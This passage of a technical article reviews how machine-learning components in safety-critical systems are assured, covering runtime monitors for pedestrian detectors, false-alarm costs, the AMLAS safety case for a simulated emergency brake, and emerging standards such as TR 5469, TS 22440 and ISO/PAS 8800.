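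They also tried the algorithm on 16 clear-weather recordings from Waymo's cars, with 7,565 obstacles that the car could have hit. An automatic comparison found 163 apparent misses. After inspecting them by hand, the researchers attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, which left no real misses. That is encouraging, but many of the 7,565 obstacles are the same vehicles in successive images. Even if all were independent, the 3/p rule would support only the claim that the algorithm misses at most about 1 obstacle in 2,500.

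The more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. In 2026 the *Synergistic Simplex* paper still described crossing traffic as an open problem.

That paper also shows how often a cautious monitor can stop a car unnecessarily. In simulation, the researchers made the network miss an obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in all ten runs without the monitor and in none with the monitor. When the obstacle was in the next lane and harmless, the monitor still stopped the car in nine of ten runs. Letting the monitor use the network's lane detection raised the number of completed runs from one to seven.

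Bansal and colleagues prove that this shortcut preserves the guarantee as long as lane detection is correct and independent of obstacle detection. But in their experiment, both outputs came from one end-to-end model using the same camera and lidar data. Glare or a faulty sensor could cause errors in both at once, so the assumption of independence needs more support than the paper provides.

The monitor and fallback pattern therefore still works where trusted sensors can measure the danger directly, as with the robot arm and the aircraft. It works only partly for the pedestrian detector. A conventional lidar channel can take over the integrity requirement for stationary obstacles at moderate speed, but detecting a crossing pedestrian still depends largely on the network.

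### Monitors that watch the network itself

If no second perception system is available, developers can monitor the network for signs that it is about to be wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor. An operating domain monitor checks that the system is still in the conditions it was designed for. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs unlike the training data. A model-scope monitor checks the network's internal values or outputs for signs of an error.

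*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three problems that a car built for Europe can have with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may hardly appear in the training images. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that was in its training data, in which case the input doesn't look unusual.

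Dario and colleagues tried all three monitors on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. It was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 simulated images. From their results, one can work out how each monitor treated the network's right and wrong answers:

| Monitor | What it checks | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | aircraft's position and angle | 23% | 20% |
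| Out-of-distribution | brightness, saturation, edges and entropy | 20% | 19% |
| Model scope | internal values of the network | 20% | 8% |
| All three | | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same percentage in both columns, so the out-of-distribution check was hardly better than chance at finding errors. It was much better at noticing damaged images, but the network can still be right about a damaged image. With the lightest level of added noise, the network was right on 68% of images, and the monitor rejected practically all of them. The operating domain check is justified separately, because it keeps the network out of conditions for which developers have no evidence. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

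A monitor trained specifically to predict missed people works better than standard out-of-distribution methods. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compared a detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and trained a monitor to recognise the mismatch that goes with a miss. The detector alone found 64.3% of people in everyday photographs. When the monitor was set to reject 5% of the good images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that remained. With standard out-of-distribution methods, it found at most 65.5%.

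This is a large improvement, but the detector still missed about one person in six in images that the monitor accepted. In rain, snow and fog, the gain shrank to five percentage points. The monitor is also a learned component, so it can't take over an integrity requirement that the detector couldn't meet.

Uncertainty estimates have a more basic problem, which is that a pedestrian the detector misses altogether has no confidence score. A detector usually attaches a score to each object it reports, and developers can obtain other estimates by comparing the members of an ensemble. The scores also need calibration, so that detections with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, because networks are often wrong with high confidence. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) used a lidar detector's highest confidence score to predict misses. The score did worse than guessing, probably because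 crowded scenes contain both more misses and more confident detections.

### What false alarms cost in needless braking

Researchers often summarise a monitor by how well it ranks bad inputs above good ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains that a monitor in use has a single alarm threshold, so its false-alarm rate at that threshold also matters. A common measure is the false-alarm rate when the monitor catches 95% of bad inputs, which is about 95% for a monitor that guesses.

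Yatbaz and colleagues report the false-alarm rate at several thresholds. Their monitor follows a lidar detector's internal values over four successive frames and raises an alarm if it predicts that the detector has missed a road user ahead. The test set has 6,019 frames, recorded at two per second, or about 50 minutes of driving. The detector missed something in 918 of them. If the car braked at every alarm, the false-alarm rates would mean the following:

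| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | False-alarm rate | False alarms per minute | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 24 | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 51 | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 65 | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 77 | 18% |

Even at the most lenient setting, the car would brake unnecessarily every two or three seconds and still fail to respond to half the frames with a missed detection. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight supervisory signal, not as a safety mechanism on its own, and these figures support that.

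A false alarm rate of 5% is far too high for braking, even if it sounds low in a benchmark. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the monitor would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. Limiting needless braking to once in 1,000 hours would require no more than one false alarm in 36 million images. Waiting for five alarms in a row would reduce needless braking to about once in 90 hours if false alarms were independent. But false alarms tend to persist from image to image, as misses do, and waiting also delays braking by half a second.

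A milder response makes more false alarms tolerable. The car could ease off the accelerator or keep a longer distance, which does little harm if the alarm is false but may not be enough if it is real. Switching off the emergency brake and warning the driver avoids needless braking but also removes the brake's protection. These monitors are easier to justify for choosing which recordings people should label for the next round of training, where a false alarm only means that someone looks at an image unnecessarily.

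## Safety cases as a replacement for prescribed techniques

No single technique gives enough evidence about the pedestrian detector. Its developers may have tests on separate encounters, a lidar monitor that works for stationary obstacles, and a proof that the braking software stops the car in time. An assessor also needs to know how these pieces fit together and what they leave out, which a safety case is meant to explain.

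Developers of hand-written software write safety cases too, but they mainly have to show that they used the techniques recommended in the standard's tables. Where the tables don't fit, developers can choose other techniques if they explain why the results make the product safe.

### A short argument for the emergency brake

A claim is a statement that may be true or false, such as "on country roads in daylight, the car fails to brake for at most 1 in 5,000 pedestrians in its path". Evidence is something an assessor can examine, such as a test report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and an assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it. For the brake, the argument might go like this:

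1. The car fails to brake only if the detector misses the pedestrian or something goes wrong after a detection. If each happens in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, the car fails in at most 1 in 5,000.
2. The detector missed nobody in 30,000 separate encounters. By the 3/p rule, this supports a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.
3. A proof of the braking code, a timing analysis and a fault tree for the hardware support the same limit for everything after the detection.
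4. The argument assumes that the test encounters have the same mix of conditions as real driving.

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. If a test driver finds that the detector regularly misses people carrying ladders, that rebuts the claim about the miss rate. If the test recordings come from the same streets as the training images, that undercuts the claim, because the 30,000 encounters no longer show that the detector is good enough, even if it is.

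Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, write defeaters as sentences beginning with "unless". For example, the claim that a drone's battery has enough charge for the flight holds unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. A developer could tick off "probabilistic testing" on a checklist even if the streets overlapped, but in a safety case the overlap is a specific objection that somebody has to answer.

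### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* provides templates for arguing that a learned component is safe. Developers work through six stages and fill in part of the argument at the end of each.

| Stage | What developers produce | What they then claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | safety requirements for the learned component, based on the hazards of the whole system | the component meets these requirements in its stated environment |
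| 2. Requirements | measurable requirements on performance and robustness, checked by expert review or simulation | the measurable requirements preserve the intent of the original ones |
| 3. Data | data requirements, three data sets, a log of how the team made them, and validation results | the data is good enough for training and testing |
| 4. Training | the model, a log of design decisions, and internal test results | the team chose and trained a suitable model |
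| 5. Verification | results of independent tests or proofs, and a log of how the team kept the test data from the developers | the model meets each requirement on new inputs |
| 6. Deployment | a log of expected errors, and test results for the complete system | the system stays safe despite these errors |

Developers often have to go back a stage. If the model fails in bright sunlight, for example, they may need to collect more images and train it again.

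The people who collect data for the fifth stage try to break the model, so they focus on difficult conditions. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but developers must reweight the results, as in importance sampling, before using them to estimate the model's miss rate on the road.

AMLAS covers only the learned component. It takes the acceptable level of risk as an input, and its first argument includes an explicit assumption that the requirements passed down from the whole system are correct. Some of its suggestions are also weak, such as using DeepXplore's neuron coverage as possible verification evidence. In another example, a car compensates for a detector's errors by taking the majority result from several consecutive images, which doesn't help if the detector misses a pedestrian in most of them.

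### A complete safety case for a simulated brake

Borg and colleagues applied all six stages to SMIRK, their simulated emergency brake, and published the code along with all 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes. In their hazard analysis, they considered missed pedestrians and unnecessary braking. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but can do almost nothing about sudden unnecessary braking, so the team added the second network, which rejects unfamiliar images.

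For the final test, engineers who had not developed the detector ran it on 208,884 images. The pedestrians were a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training data.

| Measure | Detector alone | With the second network | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | 7% |
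| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% | 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results |

Borg and colleagues concluded that the brake met all its requirements, although it did not meet the last one as they had originally written it. Choosing the original or the revised limit made no difference in the internal tests, but here the brake passes only with the revised one.

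The averages also hide a large difference between pedestrians. Adding the second network raised the number of images in which the system missed the businesswoman from 74 to 87, and the construction worker from 54 to 2,600. All the extra misses were within 50 metres. Each of these pedestrians appears in about a third of the images, so at that range the system missed the construction worker about 8% of the time, which is above the 7% limit. Another requirement is that the brake must recognise pedestrians whatever they look like, and this result is a strong rebutting defeater for the claim that it does. The consequences could be serious, because once the second network rejects an object, the system keeps ignoring it.

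The driving tests were more reassuring. The team chose 25 scenarios that cover every pair of values for six conditions, such as the pedestrian's speed and starting position. The car braked immediately in all 25, including four with the construction worker, and it never braked for simple shapes such as cones. It still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios, but both counted as passes because the requirement was only to start braking. In one collision, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the brakes barely slowed the car. By the 3/p rule, 25 successes can only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 8.

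Borg and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The simulated road contained only objects they had added, so the detector encountered very few things it could mistake for a person. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The team wrote the software in Python, which they consider a poor choice for safety-critical code, and they left out deliberate attacks and interactions with other driver-assistance systems. Their industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the information about who had contributed what.

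Even so, this is the best public example of a safety case for a learned component. An outsider can find the problem with the construction worker only because the team published its requirements and detailed results.

### Three properties and an aircraft lamp

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, tried two approaches on ADIMA, a system that identifies lamps connected to an aircraft computer by their electrical behaviour. ADIMA uses one network to reject unfamiliar devices and another to identify the colour of the LED. It could control cabin lighting, at level D, or emergency lighting, at level A. If it mistook another device for an LED, it could start a fire.

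The researchers first compared their work with the objectives in EASA's guidance. They left more than a dozen uncovered, some because level D doesn't require them and others because the project didn't include formal plans or independent reviewers. One uncovered objective is to confirm that the operating domain and the data are appropriate. Luettig and colleagues said they lacked a reliable way to decide how much data was enough. They set aside the objectives on human factors, explainability and ethics because ADIMA has no contact with the crew.

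They then used the Overarching Properties, a framework that a working group developed with NASA and the FAA. Instead of following a fixed list of objectives, developers argue for three properties:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is a correct and complete account of what people want the system to do.
- **Correctness:** the implementation behaves as defined under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

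The airbag that opened when a car hit a pothole was correct because it met its specification, but it failed on intent because the specification didn't match the desired behavior. Innocuity means that anything in the implementation that the specification doesn't require has no unacceptable effect. This is the hardest property to show for a neural network, because individual parameters can't be traced back to requirements.

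Luettig and colleagues found defeaters under all three properties. They could not show that their list of operating conditions was complete or that they had thought of every device someone might plug in. They had no accepted way to measure whether they had tested enough, and they could not be sure they had found every source of unintended behaviour.

Their experiments justify these doubts. The network that names colours made no mistakes on its training and validation data, but when the researchers connected motors or left the socket empty, it still named an LED colour every time, usually with 100% confidence. The other network caught those errors, but it accepted an unfamiliar type of green LED that behaves electrically like a blue one. The researchers found that LED by chance while testing the effect of temperature.

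They also accepted high error rates, partly because an aged LED still lights up. The system classed 14% of new LEDs as aged and 16.5% of aged ones as new, while the written requirement for judging an LED's health specifies 5% and 1%. Accepting these rates may be reasonable, but an assessor would want to know why the requirement was stricter.

### Confirmation bias and Assurance 2.0

The people who write a safety case usually want the product to be approved, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. Gohar and colleagues warn that without a systematic method, the search for defeaters can become superficial and depend on who does the review.

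*Assurance 2.0* (2020) attempts to correct this by requiring a systematic search for defeaters and a record of how developers answered each one. It also favours deductive arguments, in which the main claim must be true if the claims below it are true. The first step of the brake argument is deductive, because every failure to brake happens either at the detector or after it. When the steps are deductive, the remaining doubt is about the evidence and assumptions, which an assessor can examine. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how reviewers can also build a counter-case, an argument for the opposite of the claim.

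A search finds only the defeaters that somebody thinks of. To help, Gohar and colleagues sorted known defeaters into seven categories, including faulty logic, unexpected operating conditions and invalid evidence. One example is a wind prediction model whose training data left out the wind patterns around tall buildings. Their search of 20 years of literature produced only six usable safety arguments, some of them the team's own. The categories are helpful prompts, but the sample is too small to show that they are complete.

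### What the test results say about risk

Test metrics are often only loosely connected to risk. AMLAS acknowledges that developers generally can't measure a model's safety directly. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is much less dangerous for a car than misreading it as 70, but an accuracy score counts each as one error. Developers can set separate limits for dangerous errors, but they still have to derive those limits from an acceptable number of accidents, a step missing from SMIRK's 93% accuracy requirement. A safety case makes it easier to notice that this derivation is missing, but doesn't supply it.

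Developers can raise the confidence figure for a safety case without new evidence by changing their assumption about how errors in its claims are related. Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true and its developers are 95% sure of each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten claims are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance is 50% if at most one claim can be false, and 95% if the claims are either all true or all false. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

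Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a safety case. This avoids false precision, but somebody still has to decide when the evidence is good enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and found that it leaves practitioners to set that threshold. Developers may accept a doubt they can't remove as a residual risk, and may ignore it when weighing the evidence if they judge it to be minor, so the result depends heavily on who makes that judgment.

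*Defeater Cards* proposes recording the reasons, assumptions and severity for each defeater, including those that developers dismiss. A reviewer could then check why a team had accepted, for example, a 16.5% error rate, although the judgement still wouldn't be objective.

There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Gohar and colleagues report that flawed safety cases contributed to several aviation incidents by making people overconfident, but this doesn't show whether good ones work better than checklists. A fair comparison would be difficult because serious accidents are rare and companies publish few of their safety cases. The best reason to use safety cases for learned components is that the checklists leave out too much. That reason is much weaker for inference code, where most of the prescribed techniques still work.

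### Updating the case after release

A safety case can become outdated even if the software doesn't change. AMLAS therefore requires developers to monitor their main assumptions while the system is in use. For example, if they have tested a car's detector only in daylight, the car can measure the light level and return control to the driver when it gets too dark. Skoglund and colleagues ask for similar checks on their battery estimator, because training data reflects only the conditions in which it was collected. Ullrich and colleagues suggest narrowing the conditions of use or changing the system if an assumption turns out to be wrong.

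A written argument also helps developers see what they have to redo. If they retrain the pedestrian detector, the result from the 30,000 encounters no longer applies, but they can keep the proof of the braking code. If the car goes on sale in a country with different roads, the detector stays the same, but the assumption about the mix of conditions may no longer hold.

A dynamic safety case is one that developers keep revising. Borg and colleagues left dynamic safety cases for future work. Luettig and colleagues point out that in aviation, any software update after certification requires a new certification, which can be slow and expensive.

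### Which old techniques return as evidence

Many of the prescribed techniques are still useful in a safety case, but each supports only certain claims.

| Technique | Claim it can support for the emergency brake | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | the requirements and data specification leave nothing important out | moderate; for SMIRK, it led to two new requirements, on pedestrians' size and appearance |
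| Statistical testing | the detector rarely misses pedestrians | high, if the encounters are separate and representative |
| Testing pairs of conditions | the tests include a wide range of scenes | moderate, but gives no failure rate |
| Fault trees and FMEA | engineers have identified the dangerous failures | high for the system around the network, lower for causes in training |
| Fault injection | the system tolerates broken hardware or disturbed sensor readings | high, but only for the kinds of fault injected |
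| Formal verification | the braking software works for every input | high for that software, very low for recognising people |
| Coding rules, code coverage and tool qualification | the car runs the trained network faithfully | high for the inference code, none for the parameters |
| Neuron coverage | the team has tested the network enough | close to none |

A runtime monitor can reduce how much developers have to show about the network. Skoglund and colleagues caution that some of the safety requirements still apply to the network unless the monitor can intervene in every dangerous failure. The lidar monitor can't do this for crossing pedestrians, so the safety argument for that case still depends mainly on statistical tests of the detector.

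## What ISO/IEC TS 22440 and the other new standards ask for

The safety case for the pedestrian detector depends mainly on statistical tests, so somebody has to decide how many tests are enough and what other evidence is needed. For hand-written software, developers can look up the expected techniques for their integrity level in tables. Committees for general industry, road vehicles and aviation are now working on comparable guidance for learned components.

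The work for industry and road vehicles builds on TR 5469, the 2024 technical report, which contains no requirements. Ladkin points out that courts treat IEC documents as a guide to how the profession sees its own practice, even when the text is only informative, so the report could matter after an accident.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies each AI element on two scales. The usage level describes what the AI has to do with the safety function:

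| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | works in the safety-related system and can make automatic decisions | the pedestrian detector |
| A2 | works in the safety-related system but can't make automatic decisions | a network that looks for signs of a failing camera |
| B1 | helps develop a function that can make automatic decisions | a tool that writes the braking code |
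| B2 | helps develop a function that can't make automatic decisions | a tool that writes the code for a fault display |
| C | is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | a network that keeps a longer distance, so the emergency brake acts less often |
| D | is outside the safety function and isolated from it | a voice assistant on a separate computer |

The level depends on the design of the whole system. If a conventional monitor met the entire safety requirement, the detector would probably move to level C, because it would only affect how often the monitor had to act. The lidar monitor can't meet that requirement for crossing pedestrians, so the detector stays at A1.

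The technology class describes how far existing standards can assure the element. In Class I, they are enough. In Class II, they cover only part of what is needed, but developers can find other methods for the rest. In Class III, no adequate methods are known. Combining the two scales gives the following:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | existing standards | existing standards plus suitable additional requirements | no adequate set of requirements known in 2024 |
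| D | existing standards | existing standards | existing standards |

The inference code can be in Class I. Annex B of the Bureau of Indian Standards text puts a neural network that processes car camera images, such as one that recognizes pedestrians, at level A1 and in Class II because developers can still find methods that give the network the properties it needs.

This reasoning is close to circular. A developer who thinks the available methods are good enough will put the detector in Class II, and an assessor who disagrees will put it in Class III. The classification helps separate the inference code from the trained model, but it can't settle whether the evidence for the model is sufficient. Nor can the table, which gives the same general answer for a Class II network at every level from A1 to C.

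### From desired properties to acceptance criteria

Developers find the additional requirements for a Class II element by considering three stages: acquiring data, learning from data and human knowledge, and producing outputs. For the detector, these stages are collecting street images, training the network, and processing new images in the car.

For each stage, developers choose desirable properties, divide them into topics and select methods for each topic. They then set acceptance criteria, which may include numerical limits. An overall argument, such as a safety case, must show that these criteria fit a general rule for acceptable risk. Such a rule could require the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, or the new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.

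Annex B lists seven properties for the camera network, including how to specify a pedestrian's appearance and whether small disturbances can change the output. It works through only the first. It suggests specifying the amount and type of data, choosing images by hand, and using active learning, in which an algorithm picks the images that people should label next. In its labelling example, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in every image, and a third person repeats the work on a random 10%. This would reveal disagreements between annotators, but not a half-hidden pedestrian whom all three overlook. The annex sets no minimum level of agreement.

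The same annex has a more convincing example, a robot that carries materials through a warehouse. A network turns camera images into a depth image, which gives the distance to each point in view. Ordinary software converts this into a 3D view and stops the robot if something is too close. The network is also at level A1 and in Class II, but engineers can check its output against measured distances. They can also trace its requirements to existing standards for safety sensors. The robot stops for any obstacle, so it doesn't need a definition of a person.

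Annex C, which mostly quotes an earlier publication, comes closer to the old tables of techniques. It grades methods by whether the requirements are low, middle or high:

| Requirements | Coverage of the data | Robustness of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Low | some data for each major risk factor | general methods such as cross-validation, which repeats training and testing on different splits of the data |
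| Middle | in principle, every pair of values for the most relevant risk factors | training and testing with adversarial images |
| High | a standard that engineers set for each risk, such as covering every group of three values | calculating how far an input can change before the answer changes |

Each level also includes the methods of the levels below it. The annex doesn't link its levels to SILs, so a developer with a SIL 2 function still has to choose a level. If there is too little training data for some case, developers may relax the coverage standard and record what they check in tests of the whole system instead. This concession is practical, but it applies to the rare scenes where good evidence matters most. The strictest robustness method, like other proofs about small changes to an image, doesn't show that the network recognises pedestrians.

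### Does the model fit adaptive control?

Ladkin objects that TR 5469's description of AI doesn't fit adaptive control, an early safety-related use of neural networks. In 1989 a DC-10 airliner lost all its aerodynamic controls, and the crew steered with engine thrust until the plane crashed at Sioux City. According to Ladkin, NASA later put a neural network between the pilot and the engines of an MD-11, the DC-10's successor. The pilot used the normal controls, and the network translated the pilot's inputs into thrust commands and kept learning during the flight.

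Ladkin quotes a description in which a model stores knowledge and an algorithm uses it to produce an output such as a prediction. The algorithm is ordinary software, much like a library, and the model contains all the AI. An adaptive controller both contains the network and sends commands to the engines, so it doesn't divide this way, and a wrong command can directly cause harm. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 won't adequately address the safety of such controllers.

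The published text differs from the wording Ladkin quotes, which weakens the objection. The published text describes a model that computes results from its inputs and parameters, and a network that outputs thrust commands fits that description. But Ladkin's conclusion still holds for the MD-11 controller because TR 5469 allows no learning in use at levels A1 to C, so its classification does not cover a safety-related controller that keeps learning in flight.

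Ladkin proposes describing models by their precision, accuracy and traceability. A model is vague, rather than precise, if questions about its subject don't always have definite answers. It is accurate if its answers match reality, and traceable if it can output the reasoning behind them. A network that examines medical scans could be vague but traceable if it showed which organs it had identified and which areas looked abnormal. A typical pedestrian detector is vague and not traceable, so the case for it depends on accuracy, which engineers have to show through statistical testing.

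### What is publicly known about TS 22440

TS 22440 is meant to develop TR 5469 into requirements. The original proposal, which BSI opened for comment, said that gaps in the existing functional safety standards make it hard for industries to adopt AI. A Serbian standards catalogue shows that ISO and IEC dropped the plan for a single document on 6 May 2024. There are now three parts:

- *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* contains the requirements.
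- *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 2* contains guidance.
- *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples.

The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, which is still the current stage in its catalogue entry. The entries for Parts 1 and 2 show only that ISO and IEC registered them in May 2024, but both are probably further along. The specification is also described as a committee draft in the abstract of a talk by Alexander Hirsch of the chip maker Nvidia, which the safety consultancy exida announced for a symposium in June 2026. National committees still have to approve a later draft before publication.

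The drafts are not public, but the scope statements are. According to the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 covers three situations:

- AI works within a safety function.
- A safety function without AI keeps an AI-controlled system safe.
- Developers use AI to design, develop or verify a safety function.

Developers are to use Part 1 together with the functional safety standard that applies to their product, so it doesn't replace IEC 61508. BSI says experts from ISO/IEC's AI committee and IEC's functional safety committee are writing the series in a joint working group. Part 3 also considers how security threats can affect safety, and gives details on machine learning.

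exida's published abstract on the draft lists four topics: classifying AI systems, analysing their faults, mitigating those faults, and testing. It says that AI systems have faults that best practice for ordinary software does not cover. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the direction of the work before a meeting of the group in Sydney. *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025) emphasises explaining established parts of functional safety to people who work in AI, namely requirements management, configuration management and proof that a concept is valid. Neither description mentions a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of tests.

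Part 1 will probably keep some form of TR 5469's classes, since classification is one of the four topics in the talk. The draft scope of the next edition of IEC 61508 makes a similar distinction by adding TS 22440 only when existing methods are not enough, as in Class II.

That link would give TS 22440 much more force than a technical specification normally has. Nobody has to follow one unless a contract, a regulator or another standard requires it. If the final text of IEC 61508 keeps the link, a company that claims compliance with IEC 61508 for a Class II network will also have to meet the requirements of TS 22440. The new IEC 61508 should appear in early 2027 and might refer developers to requirements that ISO and IEC haven't published yet.

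### ISO/PAS 8800 and its successor

ISO published the specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 for their performance limits. It also covers some systems outside ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

Like TS 22440, it is voluntary. Its introduction says detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk are not possible, because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology is changing so fast. It therefore focuses on principles for building a safety argument for each project. Developers derive requirements for the AI system, describe its possible inputs more precisely, and choose measurements and thresholds. They also specify, check and maintain the data sets, plan how to monitor the system in use, and reassess the argument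 periodically.

One annex covers where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning, which Salay and colleagues studied in 2017. Another describes how to identify software units in a system built around a neural network, which developers must do before applying ISO 26262's techniques for units.

Developers should not apply the specification only to components with an ASIL. Abbaspour and colleagues found that a hazard in their hands-off driving function could cause severe injuries, even though the function had no ASIL.

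ISO/PAS 8800 leaves a larger gap for AI tools that help write safety software. According to BSI's description, it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, and ISO relates the document's guidance only to usage levels A1, A2 and C. If an AI tool writes the braking code, TS 22440 should cover that use, but ISO/PAS 8800 offers little beyond its general advice on confidence in development tools.

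ISO is already working on a successor in several parts. ANSI (2026) lists February 2026 proposals for a part on definitions and concepts and another on general requirements, both then planned as publicly available specifications like the current document. In October 2026 ISO registered the second as a project for a full International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*. It is to set requirements for any AI technology and any vehicle function. Later parts are to add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning, and give examples of applications. The project is at an early stage, so developers will probably have to rely on the 2024 document for some years.

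### One failure in 10,000 hours

A project led jointly by experts from China and the United States would add numbers. Experts from Germany, France, Japan and other countries are also involved. 王 (2026) reports in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, an article in Chinese state media, that China's standards administration has approved the start of the work. The article gives no ISO number, so it is unclear how the project relates to the successor of ISO/PAS 8800. Nobody has to follow it while it is only a project.

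Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, says in the article that automated driving must not fail more than once in 10,000 operating hours. The standard is to divide this allowance among the AI subsystems in different scenarios. It will also cover system design, data sets, diagnosis and redundancy.

The target is practical to test. By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets it takes 30,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred cars driving day and night could complete in under two weeks. If engineers divided the allowance equally among ten subsystems, showing that each one met its share would take 300,000 hours, or about four months with the same cars. As usual, the cars would have to drive in all the relevant weather and places.

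However, one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours would be a very lenient limit, ten times the highest rate that IEC 61508 allows at SIL 1. A car that averages 25 miles per hour covers 250,000 miles in that time, while American roads had about one injury per 1.3 million miles in 2013. If every failure injured one person, these cars would cause injuries at about five times that rate. The target makes sense only if most failures are harmless or another part of the car prevents the accident. Its usefulness therefore depends on how the standard defines a failure, which the article doesn't explain.

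### Aviation: a draft standard and provisional guidance

EUROCAE and SAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, are jointly developing a standard on machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. In its 2024 guidance, EASA described this work as still in progress. An industry standard like this normally gains legal weight when a regulator accepts it as a way of meeting certification rules, as the FAA has done for DO-178C.

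EASA's guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more advanced automation for later. EASA describes the guidance's objectives as usable but not definitive, and left formal rules to a second phase of its AI programme. Until those rules exist, EASA can refer to the guidance in individual certification projects, so applicants have a strong reason to follow it, though doing so doesn't guarantee approval.

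EASA also reports that aviation's strict safety rules are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, which follows rules written by people, but that isn't an option for the pedestrian detector.

### Substitutes for specification, coverage and proof

The three most detailed public documents replace the old forms of evidence in similar ways:

| Document | Instead of a complete specification | Instead of structural coverage | Instead of proof of correct behaviour |
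|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | requirements on data and labelling | data for each risk factor and for combinations of them | tests and, for high requirements, analysis of small input changes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | requirements on the AI system, its inputs and its data | checks on the data sets and tests of the component | a safety argument for the project |
| EASA's guidance | a description of the operating domain, with requirements on data | checks for examples of each combination of conditions | a limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data |

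ED-324 uses the same W-shaped process as EASA. The FAA wants more emphasis on measurable properties of the finished network, which would move ED-324 closer to the Chinese project's failure rate.

Unlike the old tables, most of the new documents leave developers to choose their own methods and limits. This is reasonable because a single list would not suit both a warehouse robot and a pedestrian detector, but it also lets developers set limits that their product happens to meet. The simulated emergency brake, for example, passed its final test only under the looser of two published limits. An assessor can catch a change to the limits if developers have to set their criteria before the final test and justify them by the risk of an accident. Part 1 of TS 22440 could require this without setting the same failure rate for every product.
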